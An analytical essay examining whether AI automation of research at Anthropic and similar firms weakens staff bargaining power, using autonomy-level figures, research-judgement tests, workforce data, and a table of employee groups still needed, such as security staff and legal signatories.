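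By Amdahl's law, a doubling in speed suggests that up to half of the time in the old process went on things AI has not sped up. Some of that time went on human judgement and some on waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers, so we can't tell from this figure how far the company depends on its researchers.

Anthropic's other main measure is how much of its research Claude "leads". It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Mint explains the upper levels:

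- **AL3:** the system does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4 ("leads"):** it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** it finds a problem, then solves it and puts the solution into use without anyone's involvement.

Anthropic applied the scale to its internal records, including staff messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. People were also still closely involved at OpenAI, which reported in September that they had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

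Neither company's figures show how much the supervision matters. A person who approves work she doesn't understand counts as a supervisor, but if she left, an executive could replace her with almost anyone.

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring whose judgement is hard to replace. The company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made the better suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model of November 2025. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Researchers who usually choose well therefore seem much harder to replace than those who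 mainly carry out other people's plans.

Claude can also do a whole project if somebody defines it well. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how to get a strong model to perform well when only a weaker one supervises it. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97% of it at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

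Anthropic has reason to make its models seem less capable in a risk report, which is more reassuring if they cannot yet replace its researchers, and more capable in a filing for investors. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to argue that its model could not replace even junior researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that people answer such surveys unreliably, and that research could speed up a great deal before AI fully automates it. An executive would therefore learn little from such a survey about how far he could do without his staff.

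### Lost jobs and lost influence

Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, while its quarterly revenue grew 86-fold. Its staff could still have lost influence, since a firm can hire more people while each becomes easier to replace. Staff can also gain influence when a firm shrinks, because the few who remain after layoffs may each be harder to replace.

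Anonymous remarks by Anthropic employees, published by the company, suggest two ways staff could lose influence without losing their jobs. One employee said that when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An engineer who no longer understands the work may not notice a danger she would once have warned about. Another employee missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, now that they ask Claude instead and owe each other nothing. People who rarely need each other may find it harder to organize a petition or a walkout. Anthropic chose which remarks to publish, and nobody has measured how common either effect is.

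Outside AI development, the payments company Klarna said in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It did so because the service had got worse, and there is no sign that agents forced the change by refusing to cooperate. The return of these jobs is therefore not evidence that agents have influence over the company, and they will have no more protection than before if a later system does the job well.

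AI seems to have weakened the power staff get from their labour more than the power they get from what they know. Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, and Ghaffary reports that his departure helped drive public anxiety about the risks of AI. Coxon vouched for what his colleagues said in private, which an AI system that wrote the same code could not have done. But if AI did most of the research, fewer people would know enough to give a warning like his.

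### The people an AI company still needs

A company that used AI for nearly all of its coding would still need several groups of people. The last column lists the signs that would show it had stopped needing them.

| People | What the executive needs from them | What would show that he no longer does |
|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers | Deciding which problems to work on and which results to trust | AI systems make better choices even in cases where the researchers chose well |
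| Reviewers of code and of agents' work | Catching mistakes before they cause harm | Serious faults don't increase when people stop reviewing |
| Data-centre technicians | Replacing broken parts and keeping the power and cooling on | A large site runs for months with nobody in it |
| Staff with high-level security access | Permission to copy a model, retrain it or switch off its monitoring | One executive can do these things alone |
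| Finance chiefs, directors and lawyers | Approvals and signatures that the law requires from people | The law accepts an automated approval instead |

Senior researchers have the strongest position, because they are scarce as well as necessary. Data-centre technicians could stop the work fastest, but their skills are more common, and many of them work for the companies that rent out the computers and may never learn what the customers are doing. A strike by these technicians over an AI company's plans would require them to care about a dispute at another firm.

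Staff with security access get much of their power from rules. If copying a model requires two people's approval, either of them can prevent it, even if they would be easy to replace with someone equally skilled. An executive who can change the rule or reassign the access can quickly remove that power. Requiring the board's consent for such changes would be safer.

Legal signatures work in a similar way. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and American law requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. A finance chief who refuses to sign can cause serious trouble, even if an AI system prepared every figure. The chief executive could look for a more compliant replacement, but investors and auditors would want to know why the last one left.

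The best evidence that a company no longer needed one of these groups would be a dispute in which the group stopped work and the company ran for months without serious trouble. Executives seldom know in advance whether they can manage without a group, as Twitter's first months under Musk showed. They could find out with less risk by running one project without the group's help. Staff who heard about such a trial would have good reason to ask for the results, since their bargaining position would depend on them.
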